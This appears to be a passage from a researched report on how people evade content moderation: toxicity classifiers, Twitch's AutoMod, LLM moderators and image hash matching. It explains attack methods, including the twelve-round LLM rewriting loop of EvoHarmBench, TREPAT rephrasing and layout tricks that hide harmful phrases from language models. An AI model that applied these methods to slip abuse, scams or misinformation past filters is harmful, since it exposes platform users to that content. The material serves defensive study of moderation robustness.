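| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.27 |

The second model did so badly because it had a fixed vocabulary. It converted any word outside that vocabulary into the same "unknown" marker, so it couldn't distinguish a misspelled slur from any other rare word. A comment without spaces became a single unknown marker, and its classification depended entirely on how the model had learned to treat that marker. The first model used short sequences of characters, many of which survive a typo. Neither design helped much against added words, because harmless text offset hateful text, as in the older spam filters. A person would still recognize a threat followed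 by 20 pleasant words.

Adversarial training restored most of the lost performance, but it did almost nothing for word-based models on text without spaces. A platform can also undo many of these tricks before the text reaches the classifier by correcting spelling, converting lookalike characters to ordinary ones and splitting run-together words.

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) confirmed in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* that cleaning up altered text works against crude disguises. Swapping letters for visually similar characters cut detection by 37 percentage points on average, but by only 7 once the system converted the characters back. They also built an attack that cleaning could not easily reverse, because it replaced words with other words that people actually used.

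The researchers' simulated attacker had no access to the platform's filter, but could test as many versions of a tweet as needed on a surrogate, a different classifier trained for a similar job. The attack first found the word that contributed most to the surrogate's offensive score. It then tried replacing that word with up to 20 similar ones, and moved on to the next word if none lowered the score enough. Finally, the researchers tested the finished tweet on the filters that the attacker had never queried.

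To find replacements for offensive words that could pass a filter, the researchers gathered 13 million deleted tweets and discarded those that existing classifiers recognised as offensive. The remaining 8.5 million probably included many that software had missed but users or moderators had objected to. The researchers trained a model on these tweets to find evasive words that people used in the same contexts as offensive ones. For a typical offensive word, the first replacement that could pass a filter now came third on the list of similar words, instead of eleventh.

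Before the attack, the four main filters caught 61–69% of the offensive tweets in a standard test set. The attack lowered those rates by 11 to 46 points, depending on the filter, the surrogate model the attacker practised on, and how the attacker chose words. The largest drop was from 69% to 23%. Perspective's rate fell from 68% to between 34% and 53%. Evasions that work on one model therefore often work on another, so a platform that keeps its filter secret is still exposed to attackers who practise on a public one.

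The attack also damaged some of the messages. Human judges compared 50 altered tweets with the originals. They found 70% of the altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals, but judged that only 62% kept their full meaning and another 34% kept part of it. The attack success rate counts only attempts that pass the detector and keep their harmful meaning, so it must be lower than the fall in detection suggests. The researchers did not report how many tweets met both conditions.

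Twitter could use the deleted tweets better than the attacker could, because it knew why it had deleted each one. A platform can find where its filter is weak by collecting abuse that people caught but software missed.

### Why good test scores hid the weakness

Many of these models had scored well in the papers that introduced them. Their developers had tested them the usual way, on held-out data, which is the part of a labelled collection not used for training. These data are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training data, cover the same topics and were labelled by the same people.

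Gröndahl and colleagues tested models on one another's data and found that the choice of training data mattered far more than the choice of model. A model that scored 0.86 on Wikipedia comments scored between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections of tweets. Another, trained on racist and sexist tweets, fell from 0.83 to 0.14 when tested on the Wikipedia comments. When the researchers retrained each type of model on each collection, the types performed about equally well. Some of the gap between collections comes from different definitions, since one collection labelled personal attacks and another labelled racism and sexism, and no model could match both sets of labels.

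The way researchers gather examples is another part of the explanation. Hate speech is rare, so a random sample of posts contains very little. Researchers built one of the collections in the test by searching Twitter for known hateful phrases and asking people to label the results. Suppose a researcher finds 1,000 hateful posts this way, trains a filter on 800 and tests it on the other 200. All 1,000 contain one of the phrases, because the search could not have found them otherwise. A filter that has learned only the list of phrases can therefore find all 200 test posts, for perfect recall.

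Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021) argue in *AAA: Fair Evaluation for Abuse Detection Systems Wanted* that the way researchers select posts leads models to rely on cue words, including group names such as "gay" and "black" that are not abusive in themselves. The same words predict the labels in held-out data, so a model that relies on them gets a high score. They propose modifying the developer's own training and test data to produce hard cases, which lower the score of a model that depends on individual words.

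HateCheck, a test suite by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), has 29 tests, each for a different ability a hate speech filter should have. Some check whether the filter still recognises hate after a change in spelling. Others use permitted sentences that resemble hate, such as a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. Engineers can see from the results which kinds of sentence a filter gets wrong, which they can't learn from a single average score over thousands of posts. The team tested two research models and two commercial ones and found serious weaknesses in all of them, including a tendency to flag people who were answering hate speech.

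Filters that depend on single words can flag harmless text and miss abusive text. In Gröndahl and colleagues' experiments, adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its Perspective score from 0.03 to 0.82. One research model treated words outside its vocabulary as a sign of harmless speech. It correctly left 89% of merely offensive tweets alone, far more than the other models, because more than 40% of the words in a typical tweet of that kind were outside its vocabulary. For the same reason, it would have let through anyone who misspelled a slur.

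### The filter in Twitch's live chat

Most of these experiments used research models, but *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in daily use. The streaming service Twitch offers streamers a tool called AutoMod, which holds back suspicious chat messages. From December 2024 to January 2025, the researchers opened streams that nobody else could see, set the filters for discrimination and slurs to maximum, and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four existing collections.

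AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On a collection of real posts that annotators agreed were offensive, it caught 19%. On two collections of implicit hate, which works through stereotypes and insinuation, it caught 6% and 7%. It did best, at 41%, on a collection that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. All the strictness settings above zero performed within about one percentage point of one another.

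These figures don't estimate what share of hate gets through on Twitch, because two of the four collections consist of the subtle kind, which may be rarer in a live chat than plain insults, and many streamers also have human moderators. But in a similar comparison, seven open language models, given Twitch's guidelines and no special training, detected 72–86% of the hateful messages, though a live chat needs decisions within moments and at very low cost.

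A second experiment explains most of the failures. The researchers took 110 offensive messages that contained no slurs and that AutoMod had let through. In each message, they replaced only the name of the group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then caught all 110, so the slurs must have made the difference.

The researchers also tested whether AutoMod blocks acceptable uses of sensitive words, which Twitch's rules allow in an empowering or affectionate context. They had GPT-4o write educational and supportive sentences around 20 sensitive terms, none of them slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the maximum. It was thus much more likely to block a plain discussion of discrimination than politely worded contempt.

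Attackers can exploit this dependence on words. In a third experiment, the researchers took 50 sensitive fragments that AutoMod blocked every time and had GPT-4o make six kinds of small changes to them, such as altering the spelling or adding punctuation. With some kinds of change, AutoMod caught only 4% of the fragments. It did better on a few very common slurs, which it recognised after five of the six kinds of change. Twitch had presumably covered variants of the worst words, which a platform can do for a short list of words but not for a whole language.

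AutoMod also evaluated each message separately, so earlier abuse from an account did not make its next message more likely to be blocked. When the researchers posted 100 hateful messages in a row, AutoMod blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless messages, it blocked the same 35.

Twitch's account bans gave the researchers more trouble than its text filter. Twitch repeatedly banned their bots, even though they kept to the permitted posting rate, and the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts to finish the work. GPT-4o could change the words in a moment, but replacing the accounts required phone numbers and email addresses. The researchers suspect that an anti-fraud system was responsible for the bans.

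Shukla and colleagues cite a study by Hartmann and others, published at about the same time, of moderation services sold to other websites. Like Twitch's filter, most of those services missed implicit hate, blocked educational posts and counter-speech, and relied heavily on the names of groups.

### When a disguise loses its readers

An evader who keeps changing words to get past filters risks making the message unrecognisable to people too. Marc Owen-Jones, the researcher who was invited to the carrot group, told the BBC that he was confused at first, before he understood what the emoji stood for. A less patient visitor might have left without working it out. Rachel Moran, who studied vaccine misinformation, told Steinberg that codes probably reduce a claim's reach because outsiders don't understand them, but that they may also bind insiders more closely to the group.

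Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, turn this into a measurable trade-off. Let d be the amount of disguise, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the message and D(d) the chance that the filter detects it. An evader who wants to reach as many people as possible will choose the d that maximises

U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Suppose that when two words are altered, 80% of readers understand a message and the filter catches it 70% of the time. The message then gets through to and is understood by 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, of its potential audience. With four altered words, 40% understand it and the filter catches 20%, which gives 32%. With six, the filter catches hardly any copies, but if only 15% of readers can understand the message, the result can't exceed 15%. Four is the best of these choices, and it still loses about two thirds of the potential audience.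 An imperfect filter can therefore do some good if it makes evaders alter their messages so much that fewer readers understand them.

The researchers expect both quantities to fall along an S-shaped curve as the disguise gets heavier. For understanding, they write

U(d) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

where β is the amount of disguise at which half the readers are lost and α sets how suddenly this happens. β depends on what writer and reader already share. A group that has used a code word for a year has a much higher β than a stranger who comes across one of its posts.

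To test the idea, they wrote 20 false statements about Covid-19, each 10 to 15 words long, and disguised between one and five of the most important words in seven different ways, producing 700 messages. Seven language models then judged whether each message was misinformation, as a filter would, and tried to recover the original words, as a reader would. The table shows the number of altered words at which one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed half the time.

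| Kind of disguise | As filter | As reader |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling that is not a word | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Sound-alike spelling | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Emoji | more than 5 | 2.7 |
| Abbreviation | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Change into another real word | 3.3 | more than 5 |
| Code word | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The misspellings that defeated the filters of 2018 were close to useless here, because the model could still work out the words and flag the message. Code words got past the model after fewer than two substitutions, but by then it could no longer recover the message's meaning. Emoji and paraphrases also reduced the model's comprehension more than they helped messages evade it. Only turning a word into a different real word clearly let messages evade the filter while the model could still recover their meaning. GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast showed a similar gap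 between evasion and comprehension. Three smaller models did not, because they could no longer recover the meaning after a single change.

Detection fell as the disguise grew heavier in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and understanding fell in 33. The general pattern is fairly solid, but the exact thresholds are not, because they come from 20 English sentences on one subject. More importantly, no people took part. A human reader can get the point without recovering the exact word, and can use the picture, the name of the group and the replies. The models had only single sentences, so the test probably overstates how quickly heavier disguise stops people who know the code from understanding it.

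The real communities fit this interpretation. Eating-disorder hashtags on Instagram became more distorted without losing likes, since anyone who knows the subject can still read a misspelled tag. In the carrot group, the rules included the code, and members would have learned it soon after joining.

As filters become better at undoing misspellings, evaders have to rely more on codes that someone must explain. Fillies and colleagues consider this a gain for moderation, because codes take effort to establish and make it harder for outsiders to join in. The size of the gain depends on whom the writer needs to reach. Someone spreading a false rumour, or a scammer looking for new victims, needs strangers to understand the message immediately. But a closed group that encourages self-harm can do a lot of damage with a vocabulary only its members know.

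## Are large language models harder to evade than older filters?

Large language models (LLMs) detect many of the disguises that defeated older filters. But when someone keeps rewriting a post until it passes, even leading models miss most of what they should catch, and some text that people can easily read gets past them almost every time.

An LLM moderator is a large language model that judges content against a policy. The platform gives the model written instructions, called a prompt, and may also fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled posts. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt for a rule against advertising that lures users to other sites. Under this prompt, the model should block posts with explicit contact details but allow vague phrases such as "contact me". It should also consider the context, let a post through if the evidence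 is insufficient, and give a short reason for its verdict. The paper's prompt for gambling and fraud also makes exceptions for news reports and warnings about scams.

### What changes when the filter works from a written policy

An older classifier has to learn each exception to a rule from labelled examples. If a platform bans a new kind of scam, its staff must collect posts, label them and retrain the model. With an LLM moderator, they can instead add a sentence to the prompt. This shortens only the delay between noticing the problem and responding to it.

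LLMs don't depend on a fixed list of whole words. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a misspelled slur reaches the model as several familiar fragments instead of a single "unknown" marker. Because they have learned from a huge range of text, they can often distinguish a threat from a news report about one. This probably helps explain why LLMs caught far more hateful messages than Twitch's own filter did. They can also consider earlier messages in a conversation if the platform supplies them.

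Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, tested 13 moderation systems against three older attacks that alter the characters or words of a harmful phrase. About 32% of the altered phrases got past Perspective, compared with 8–10% for GPT-4o and 5–8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of that gap existed before the attack, since Perspective missed between 6% and 38% of the undisguised phrases, depending on the type of abuse, while GPT-4o missed at most 11%. Some LLMs did worse than Perspective, including ShieldGemma 2B, a small Google model built for moderation, which let 62% of the altered phrases through.

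Other causes of brittleness remain. When the model blocks a post, the person who wrote it still learns that that version of the post failed. A model has no information about what a code word means if a closed group invented it last week. There is also still a trade-off between precision and recall, because instructing the model to let doubtful posts through has much the same effect as setting a high threshold.

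### Twelve rounds of rewriting

Jian and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, tested LLM moderators against a simulated adaptive adversary. They started with 5,002 real posts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. Professional moderators labelled each post with the rule it broke, its plain meaning and how its writer had disguised it. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises.

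The attacker develops one set of rewriting instructions for each cluster, which it could reuse on similar posts. Each round has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to the current instructions.
2. The moderator passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A language model compares each rewrite with the original and rates, from 1 to 5, how well a person could still recover the harmful meaning.
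4. A language model examines what went wrong and proposes new instructions, which the attacker keeps only if they improve the cluster's score.

The score is the average of b × c over the posts in the cluster, where b is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it, and c is (rating − 1) / 4. A rewrite that passes but has lost its meaning therefore scores 0. The attack success rate counts rewrites that pass with a rating of at least 3.

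The table compares this rate after 12 rounds with a baseline in which the moderators judged the same posts without any rewriting.

| Moderator | Original posts missed | Attack success after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
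| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

At baseline, the LLMs caught 57–68% of the original posts, which were already disguised well enough to get past the platforms' own moderation. A platform that added one of these models as a second check might therefore catch many posts it now misses. However, the researchers didn't measure how many permitted posts the models would wrongly flag.

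Rewriting roughly doubled the share of posts that got through, with most of the increase in the early rounds. In 139 of the 229 clusters, the average attack success rate was above 80%. The rate was highest for pornography, at 92%, and lowest for abuse, at 63%, perhaps because a rewritten insult still has to sound insulting, while an advert only has to tell people where to go. In one cluster of gambling promotions, the seven models caught every original post but missed 86% after rewriting.

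Six smaller models did even worse, with an average attack success rate of 91%. Three were versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform, half of them harmful. Fine-tuning lowered the rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for Qwen3-4B, but raised it from 91.2% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 90.6% to 92.5% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These changes are small, since results varied by up to 1.5 percentage points between runs when the researchers repeated the attack on 20 clusters. The training posts covered the same kinds of abuse as the test, but none came from an attacker adapting to the model, as they would in adversarial training.

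### How far these results apply

The attack's success depended heavily on which model rewrote the posts. The main test used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which the researchers chose because it was less likely to refuse. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time with DeepSeek, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. Gemini missed 37.1% of the original posts, so rewriting with Qwen3-32B barely helped, and using GPT-5.5 was less effective than leaving the posts unchanged. GPT-5.5 refused, gave warnings or wrote harmless versions in 79% of cases. Safeguards in one company's model can therefore hinder an evader who uses that model, but they don't stop anyone from switching to a more compliant one.

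The simulated attacker also had advantages that a real one would often lack. It received the moderator's reason for every decision, whereas platforms rarely tell spammers which clue led to a block. It could also fail any number of times. A cluster contains 22 posts on average, so 12 rounds involve submitting at least 260 violating posts. If a platform suspended accounts after a few blocked posts, the attacker would have to keep opening new accounts.

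Attackers can avoid some of that trouble by practising on a different model. Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them unchanged to the other two models. Of these, 49–55% succeeded, compared with 73% when the rewrites were developed with direct feedback. The models missed 32–37% of the original posts.

The lenient prompts may also have helped the attacker. Jian and colleagues point out that leniency alone can't explain the increase, because the moderators had the same prompts in the baseline. But an attacker who can keep trying has more opportunity to exploit a lenient rule by making the evidence just ambiguous enough. A stricter prompt might narrow the gap, but it would probably produce more false positives.

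It is also unclear how many of the successful rewrites an ordinary reader would understand. The model that rated them had the original post for comparison, which someone scrolling past would not have. People checked 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator and judged that the harmful meaning survived in 84% of those rated high enough to count as successes and in 77% of those rated lower. The researchers therefore call their success rates a conservative lower bound, but the true rates could be lower. If those percentages hold for the seven leading models, the true average is between 67% and 83%, depending on how many of the low-rated rewrites got past the moderator. Even 67% is far above the baseline of 38%.

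All the posts were in Chinese, whose writing system offers many ways to disguise a word, and they came from people who had already evaded a filter. The results don't show what share of all abuse an LLM would miss, or how well it would do in English. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may be better at moderating posts, and also at rewriting them if they don't refuse.

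### Why one test is not enough

Most tests of moderation systems are static, meaning they run a fixed collection of posts through the filter once. HateCheck and the baseline in *EvoHarmBench* are both static. In an iterative test, the attacker can respond to each decision and try again.

Trying again helps even an attacker who learns nothing from it. Suppose a moderator catches 90% of disguised posts, and every new version of a post has the same independent chance of getting caught. The chance that the moderator catches all of k versions is then

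0.9^k

If a model has a 90% chance of catching each version of a post, independently of the others, an evader who tries 12 versions will get at least one through 72% of the time. Real versions of a post resemble one another, so a model that catches one will probably catch the next, which lowers the evader's chance of success, but learning from each failure raises it.

A platform needs both kinds of test because some users give up after one blocked post and others keep trying. GPT-5.5 missed 32% of posts like those in the Chinese collection without rewriting and 73% after rewriting. It would miss about 36% overall if one in ten violators were as persistent as the simulated attacker, and 52% if half were.

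A static test also becomes easier once developers train on the disguises it contains. The same happens with detectors of AI-written text. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) found that retraining cut the success rate of superficial tricks to 2.5% or less, but deeper changes of style still evaded detection.

### Fifty attempts at a false claim

The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed thousands of test messages to find the best words. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) allowed its attacker only 50 attempts per text, because social networks reportedly limit users to between 10 and 100 posts a day. The attacking system, TREPAT, asks a language model to rephrase parts of a text. TREPAT can then submit the rephrased passages whole, or split them into small edits and combine the ones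 that lower the classifier's score most.

Researchers tested a method that uses a language model to rephrase text on classifiers for propaganda, factual claims with evidence, rumours on Twitter and hyperpartisan news. Against BERT, a 2018 language model that developers often fine-tune as a filter, whole rephrasings changed the decision for 64% of factual claims within 50 attempts. The best of the older attacks, which replace single words, changed it for 31%. For news articles, which averaged 709 words, the figures were 30% and 11%. A longer text gives an attacker more words to test, so a method that tries them one by one soon uses up its attempts, while a language model can propose several sensible changes at once.

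An attack that changes a filter's decision can still fail as an evasion if rephrasing alters the text's meaning. On an automatic similarity scale from 0 to 1, propaganda scored 0.54 when wholly rephrased and 0.71 when TREPAT made small edits. Two linguists also compared results from TREPAT and the older attacks, and judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64–75% of the cases where they had a preference.

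The researchers also attacked two versions of Gemma, a much larger language model than BERT, and found that they were "not necessarily more robust". Developers had fine-tuned both on labelled examples, as they would an older classifier. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that work from a written policy, but it suggests that replacing an old model with a bigger one isn't enough to make a filter harder to evade. As in *EvoHarmBench*, the attacker got unusually detailed feedback. TREPAT received a numerical score after each attempt, such as "27% credible", whereas a user normally learns only whether a post was blocked.

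*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) explains that attackers can target two parts of a system that checks claims against evidence from a database or the web. A reworded claim can make the system retrieve the wrong evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Retrieval should make such systems depend less on wording, but more context helps a moderator only if an evader can't control which context it gets. The paper's attack uses two LLM agents, one to rewrite the claim and one to improve the rewriting instructions, much like the loop that Jian and colleagues built later.

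### Text that people see and models miss

Yang and colleagues exploited a difference between how people and models take in text. They hid short harmful phrases in friendly reviews of hotels, films and other products, and used layout and visual emphasis to make the phrases stand out to human readers.

People looking at a page notice words that share a colour or line up, even if other words separate them. A language model normally receives the text as a single sequence of tokens, in which position and visual style are either missing or present only as codes that the model may not connect with what a reader sees. The reader therefore sees a threat where the model receives a friendly review with a few odd words in it.

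The researchers first had 120 people compare 108 ways of presenting a phrase, then had 250 people read texts that used the 21 most promising. They kept the ten that at least 80% of readers recognised. The table shows how often five of the systems caught the phrases in plain form and when the attacker had one attempt with the most recognisable presentation, which 92% of readers understood. The ranges cover five types of abuse.

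| System | Plain phrases caught | Hidden phrases caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89–100% | 2–4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92–100% | 7–12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75–98% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 61–89% | 12–17% |
| Perspective | 62–94% | 1–6% |

With three attempts, detection fell below 1% across the systems tested, and more than 86% of readers still recognised the phrases. Repetition alone would lower detection to about this level. If a system catches 17% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it catches all three only 0.5% of the time.

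Older models were not consistently worse than LLMs in this test. Four toxicity filters based on BERT and similar models caught 60–69% of the plain phrases, fewer than most of the LLMs did. But they caught 15–20% of the hidden phrases on the first attempt, more than GPT-4o or Llama Guard did.

Harmless text also accounted for much of the evasion, as it did against the spam filters of 2005. Scattering a phrase through a friendly review got it past Perspective about 70% of the time without visual emphasis and 99% of the time with it.

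The recognition rates are probably higher than they would be on a real platform, because the researchers paid participants to look for harmful content. Someone scrolling quickly might see only a strangely formatted review. Guessing doesn't explain the results, since participants reported harmful content in only about 3% of harmless texts. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, but a newer model that receives only the sequence of tokens still doesn't receive the text's visual appearance.

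Yang and colleagues found that adding examples of the attack to a model's prompt was an unreliable defence, because it depended on the exact wording and didn't generalise well. They recommend building knowledge of these visual changes into the model itself, which a platform can't do if it rents its moderation system from another company. A platform could also remove formatting before it publishes a post, though about 80% of people could still read one of the presentations that remained. Or it could show a model an image of the post as users will see it, which would take more computing power.

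### Which side gains more from generative AI?

Experts who work against online abuse expect generative AI to help both attackers and defenders. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on five workshops with 43 of these experts, held between March 2024 and January 2025. There was one workshop each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

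The experts worried most about volume. Someone running romance scams could once message only a few victims at a time, but can now supervise many chatbots that message them. Generative AI also lets people produce abuse with little technical skill and in languages they don't speak. One child-safety expert said workloads sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. Extremism experts described AI-made memes and cartoons that lead viewers to extremist material on other sites but break no rule themselves, so even a moderator that applied the written policy perfectly would let them through.

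The experts hoped that defenders could use LLMs to moderate languages for which platforms have few human reviewers, spare reviewers the most disturbing material and help investigators trace payments between scammers. Some thought the models would eventually handle subtle cases, while others thought people would remain essential. The experts generally expected attackers to benefit first and defenders to catch up.

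The way the researchers gathered these expectations may have made them more hopeful. Google, which develops generative AI, hosted the workshops, and the organisers asked participants to write optimistic stories about how AI might reduce harm two years later. In one story, set in 2026, platforms no longer needed classifiers trained on "lots and lots of examples". The moderators in Jian and colleagues' study did work from a few lines of instructions, but the study also shows that a language model can help an evader get around those moderators within a dozen rounds.

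Cost also favours the evader. Spammers pay to run a language model only on their own posts, but a platform has to check everyone's. If one post in a thousand breaks a rule, a platform that runs an LLM on every post pays for 1,000 checks for each violation. It can save money by using a cheap filter to select suspicious posts for the LLM, but posts disguised well enough to pass the filter then never reach the LLM.

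## How are image, video and age checks evaded?

Hash matching compares files with a list of known abuse. It reliably finds unedited copies, but edited copies are harder to find, and new pictures are not on the list.

### How a fingerprint survives an edit

An ordinary hash such as MD5 changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it can't link a photo to the same photo saved in another format. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. Facebook's version for photos is PDQ, and a developer's documentation on pkg.go.dev sets out how it works:

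1. The software shrinks the picture and converts it to shades of grey.
2. It smooths the result into a grid of 64 by 64 points.
3. It converts the grid into 256 numbers that describe the broad pattern of light and dark and leave out fine detail.
4. It writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for the others, which gives a fingerprint of 256 bits.

The software compares two pictures by counting the number of positions at which their fingerprints differ, called the distance. The short fingerprints 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position, so their distance is 1. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of the 256 positions, because about half will match by chance. PDQ's developers treat a distance of 30 or less as a confident match, according to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University.

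The threshold here is the largest distance that still counts as a match. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (2021) explains that raising it catches copies with heavier edits but also produces more false matches.

Most false matches will come from different pictures with a similar layout, such as passport photos, which all show a head and shoulders against a plain background. No formula gives the number of these matches, so someone has to measure it on real collections. Matches by pure coincidence are a smaller danger. If every bit were an independent coin flip, two unrelated fingerprints would differ by 30 bits or fewer about once in 10^38 comparisons. Doubling the threshold to 60 raises that to about once in 4 × 10^17, but a platform that compared a billion uploads with ten million listed fingerprints would still expect less than one accidental match.

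### How well the fingerprints hold up

Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 abuse images from ten police investigations. When they converted the images to other file formats, 99.96% still matched the originals. Resizing also caused few misses unless the resulting image was tiny, but heavier alterations caused many. To catch more of the heavily altered images, the police would have needed several fingerprints for each picture and a matching threshold of nearly 60, which would have slowed searches and produced more false matches. The researchers concluded that PDQ works well on pictures that nobody has altered to defeat it.

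Microsoft's PhotoDNA, one of the most widely used systems for finding child abuse images, has similar strengths and weaknesses. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) found it highly resistant to compression but less so to some other edits. Steinebach also quotes a claim by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that PhotoDNA wrongly matches fewer than one picture in a trillion and misses fewer than 2% of known abuse images. He is cautious about the first figure because it may rest partly on mathematical assumptions. As far as he knows, Microsoft has published no official threshold for a match, so each user of the system chooses how to balance false matches against missed images.

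These tests mostly cover changes that happen when people save and share files. Steinebach distinguishes robustness to such changes from security, which is resistance to someone who deliberately targets the method. He argues that perceptual hashes were built for robustness, and that a determined attacker can change a fingerprint a great deal while barely changing the picture. But Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, found PhotoDNA, PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, which computes the fingerprint with a neural network, all significantly robust to attack, contrary to earlier research. They credit this partly to random variation in the hashes, and propose adding more.

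Because of this disagreement, it remains unclear how well these systems withstand a skilled attacker. The disagreement matters less for ordinary users who repost a file without editing it, and there is strong evidence that matching stops such copies. Companies can also improve matching by sharing fingerprints, which doesn't require sharing the pictures. Facebook released PDQ and a companion tool for video as open-source software in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, explain that smaller companies could then use the same fingerprints to remove the same files. Publishing the software also lets evaders test edits in private, as attackers on text filters do with public models.

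### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. According to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), no viewer reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. Facebook removed it within minutes of a call from the New Zealand police, but by then people had viewed it about 4,000 times and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy on another site.

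*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) describes how Facebook took a fingerprint of the original video so that its software could automatically remove similar ones. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared on the site. Matching thus stopped roughly four in five of the copies Facebook found that day. It must have stopped a smaller share of all copies, because the count leaves out any that the company had not yet found.

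Facebook eventually identified more than 800 visually distinct versions. Rosen attributes some to a core group who worked together to keep uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many others came from people who were not trying to evade detection, some of whom wanted to condemn the attack. They filmed a television with a phone, recorded their computer screen or re-cut the footage for a website. Each of these steps changes the picture more than saving it in another format does. Propaganda from groups such as Islamic State had been easier to match because news organisations did not rebroadcast it and few people made their own recordings.

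A platform has to find each sufficiently different version before it can stop copies of it, so every new version starts its own response lag. Facebook reduced the problem by also matching sound, which can catch copies that look different but keep the original soundtrack, such as some screen recordings. It also added more than 800 versions to a database it shares with other companies, so they didn't have to find those versions themselves.

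Matching could not detect the live broadcast because there was no earlier copy. Detection depended on a classifier, which gave the video a fairly low score for graphic violence. Facebook's *Combating Hate and Extremism* (2019) attributes this to a lack of first-person footage of violence in the training data, which is a case of distribution shift. Lowering the threshold would have risked more false alarms. Many people stream first-person shooter games, and Rosen warned that thousands of false alarms from such games could keep reviewers from finding the one video they needed to see.

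Afterwards, the company obtained footage from police firearms training in the US and Britain to train its models. According to a leaked internal review described in Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, the system needed about 12 seconds to flag a broadcast shooting, down from five minutes. Users could report violence or terrorism on a live video with one click. Facebook barred anyone it caught posting especially serious material, such as terrorist content, from live broadcasting for 30 days, even if they had posted it elsewhere on the site.

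The 12-second figure measures how fast the system flags footage it recognises, but not how often it fails to recognise a shooting. Gizmodo lists later failures, including two broadcast shootings that the system missed and a bomb threat that stayed live for hours. The restriction on broadcasting doesn't depend on recognising a video, but it can't stop an attacker with a clean record.

Videos of the attack were also still on Facebook a year later, as Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* documents. By then the company had reported removing 4.5 million items related to the attack, a broader category than copies of the video. When people deliberately preserve and re-edit a video, platforms have to keep finding and removing copies after the first day, though some surviving copies among so many don't mean that matching failed.

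### Pictures that are on no list

Every new photograph of abuse passes the matching step until somebody adds it to the list. Image generators make this gap much wider because one person can produce any number of new pictures. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and assesses child abuse imagery, reports that its analysts have seen creators generate large sets showing the same child. Listing one picture from such a set stops copies of that picture, but the others would normally need their own fingerprints.

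*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is 40% more in half the time, or nearly three times the monthly rate. The IWF's earlier *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2025, 8,029, but that total includes videos.

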